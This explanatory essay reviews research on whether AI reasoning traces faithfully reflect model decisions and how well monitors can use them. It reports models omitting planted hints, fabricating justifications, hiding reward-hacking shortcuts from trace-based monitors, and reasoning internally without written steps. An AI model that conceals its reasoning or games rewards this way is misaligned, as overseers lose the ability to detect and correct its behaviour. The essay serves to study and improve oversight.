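Monitoring depends on faithfulness, which is a different property from robustness. Suppose an assistant must choose the cheaper of two suppliers, and the prompt mentions that the manager likes the first one. The assistant picks the first because of that remark, then writes a correct price comparison that happens to support the choice. Its trace is correct but unfaithful, and a monitor cannot detect that the assistant would have picked the first supplier at any price.

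Suppose another assistant adds each supplier's founding year to its price, writes out this step in its trace, and picks the wrong supplier. This reasoning is brittle but faithful, and anyone who reads it can see the mistake.

Altering a trace shows whether the answer depends on it, but not whether the trace leaves something out. Another test by Lanham and colleagues has the same limitation. They cut traces off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the model probably wrote the rest after its answer was fixed. To find out what the answer was based on, a tester has to know at least one of the real influences on it, and the simplest way to know one is to plant it.

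### Planting a hint

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the usual test for unfaithful reasoning. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint towards a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the tester checks whether its reasoning trace mentions the professor. A trace that leaves out the hint counts as unfaithful. Miles Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023, and Anthropic applied it to reasoning models in April 2025.

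Turpin's group argued that chains of thought are systematically unfaithful. Anthropic's researchers also found frequent omissions in them, but still considered them useful for monitoring alongside other checks.

Reasoning models do better than ordinary ones on this test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested newer models and judged their traces in two ways, once with Claude Sonnet and once with a two-stage automatic pipeline. These are some of the results:

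| Model | Faithful, judged by the pipeline | Faithful, judged by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |

With Sonnet as judge, the lowest score was 39.7%, for Seed-1.6-Flash. The choice of judge changed DeepSeek-R1's score by 20 points, and the larger OLMo model ranked second of these four with Sonnet but last with the pipeline. A faithfulness rate therefore means little unless you know which hints and judging method were used.

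Zaman and Srivastava object to counting a trace as unfaithful for leaving out the hint. They argue that a trace compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it may be incomplete without being misleading. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the traces counted as unfaithful. Replacing those traces with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so some of the traces had contributed to the answer even though they left out the hint.

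They also sampled many traces per question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. They see this as a sign of incompleteness, since extra samples wouldn't help if the model never disclosed the hint. But a monitor normally has only one trace to read. If every trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time, but a monitor reading a single trace would miss it 87% of the time. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or was a pattern of black squares, extra samples hardly helped.

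### Asking the same question in reverse

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful traces without planted hints, because such hints are artificial. The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and asked 15 models each question ten times. A model that answers yes to both questions in a pair, or no to both, contradicts itself.

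For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly denied that the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, in 198 of 200 attempts. In the trace shown, it reasoned that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. Either trace might look reasonable on its own.

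A pair counted as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general lean towards yes or no on that kind of question. The rates varied widely:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

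Raising Claude's limit to 64,000 tokens made its reasoning slightly less faithful. With the shorter limit, it sometimes declined to answer because it lacked information, but with the longer one it made up reasons to answer yes or no.

These rates are far lower than those from the hint tests, partly because the denominators differ. A hint test counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all pairs, including the many on which a model had no reason to go wrong. Their method also can't detect a model that gives consistent answers for a reason it never mentions. They acknowledge that the contradictions may instead arise because reversing a question changes which facts the model recalls. As evidence against this, they found that the lean towards yes or no was partly present in the models' internal states before the reasoning began.

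### Whether to rely on traces

Two papers from July 2025 draw different conclusions from this kind of evidence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy account of a model's decision. They found that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models. They worry particularly about medicine, law and autonomous systems, where a plausible but false explanation could do serious harm. They would keep traces for communication but verify them with experiments on the model's internal states.

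Korbak and colleagues accept that traces are incomplete, but they want developers to use them while they are still available. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers, and the two positions are largely compatible. A doctor who wants to know why a model recommended a drug needs the real reason in that case, but a monitor can be worth having even if it catches only some bad behaviour, provided nobody treats a lack of alerts as proof of safety.

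Korbak and colleagues' main argument is that models have to write out some of their reasoning on hard tasks. A transformer can take only a limited number of dependent steps before it writes the next token, so it has to write down part of any long enough plan. Because models learn from human writing, they tend to use words in their ordinary senses, and people can usually understand the written reasoning.

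This doesn't guarantee that the incriminating part of the reasoning will be visible. A model might write out the harmless steps of a plan and work out the rest internally. The words might also lose their ordinary meaning, and the maze-solving models trained on shuffled traces show that text can help a model without describing its problem. Korbak and colleagues add that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. When a model doesn't need a trace, a monitor depends on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning anyway. Refusals seem to be an example, since small models often decide whether to refuse before they write anything.

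### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Training can weaken that tendency by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without properly doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

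According to a passage from Google's full safety report, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. About 11 of the 100 went unmentioned, compared with 46 of the 126. A developer who judged the run by the wording of the traces would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

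In a comparable run without access to the model's thoughts, open discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But this run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may differ in larger runs.

Training should therefore penalise shortcuts in the solution and hide the trace from whatever assigns the penalty. Even that may not be enough. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights produce both the trace and the answer, so rewarding answers for looking good can also change how the model reasons in text. Pressure on the trace is most dangerous when a model can satisfy it by leaving something out, but banning all of it would rule out some useful training. Deliberative alignment trains a model on selected chains of thought, and DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language made traces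 easier to read.

### Training traces to be informative

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding traces that reveal what the model is about to do. For one prompt, the model writes $n$ traces, each followed by an output. Let $o_i$ be the output that followed trace $i$, and $p_k$ the probability of that same output after trace $k$. The reward for trace $i$ is

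$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{p_i}{\text{mean}(p_1, \dots, p_n)}$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose there are four traces and the output is a single token. If that token has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If it has a probability of 0.9 after all four, the reward is zero, because the trace adds nothing to what the prompt already reveals. A second term discourages the model from giving old phrases new private meanings.

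The researchers tried this on a 7-billion-parameter coding model whose earlier training had taught it to leave its cheating out of its traces. The share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9% of honest solutions. Training the model just to write longer traces raised the share caught to 3.9%.

That is a large improvement, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating. If 100 of every 10,000 solutions were cheats, it would catch about 37 of them and raise about 386 false alarms. That many false alarms might be acceptable if each one only makes the model try again, but not if a person has to investigate it. The reward also has a gap, because a trace can predict an output well without giving the reason for it.

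### Control over traces, and reasoning outside them

A monitor is safer if models can't easily control what appears in their reasoning traces. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models were poor at this, but the finding doesn't apply equally to every developer's models. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its traces than any current model. Nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures such control didn't exist yet. Innocent-looking reasoning can also defeat a monitor. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that this risk is greatest when the reasoning is the main clue.

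Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing down their steps. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, September 2026) described a report in The Information that OpenAI had built Astra with "recurrent depth". A model with this design passes information through some of its layers more than once before it writes the next token, so it can take more steps without writing them down. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that, if the report is true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

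OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which implies that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. He did not deny that it uses recurrence. Both men had signed the paper in which Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure and publish how well people can monitor their models. Under the EU's code of practice, developers file this information with the European Commission's AI Office, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

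A model's depth alone is a poor guide to what it can do without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this ability directly in work published in December 2026. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. AISI also found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

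An OpenAI study that Pachocki co-wrote, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), suggests that the decline has causes besides unusual designs. Models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase models' control over their traces. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expect traces to become less useful as models improve. If they are right, the argument that hard tasks force models to reason in text will apply to fewer and fewer tasks.

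A developer can measure how much a reasoning trace helps a monitor by planting known misbehaviour and running the monitor twice, once with the trace and once with only the actions. Suppose that, at the same rate of false alarms, the monitor catches 170 of 200 planted cases with the trace and 120 without it. If, on the next version of the model, it catches 125 with the trace and still 120 without it, the trace has lost nearly all its value as a warning, even if it is still readable.
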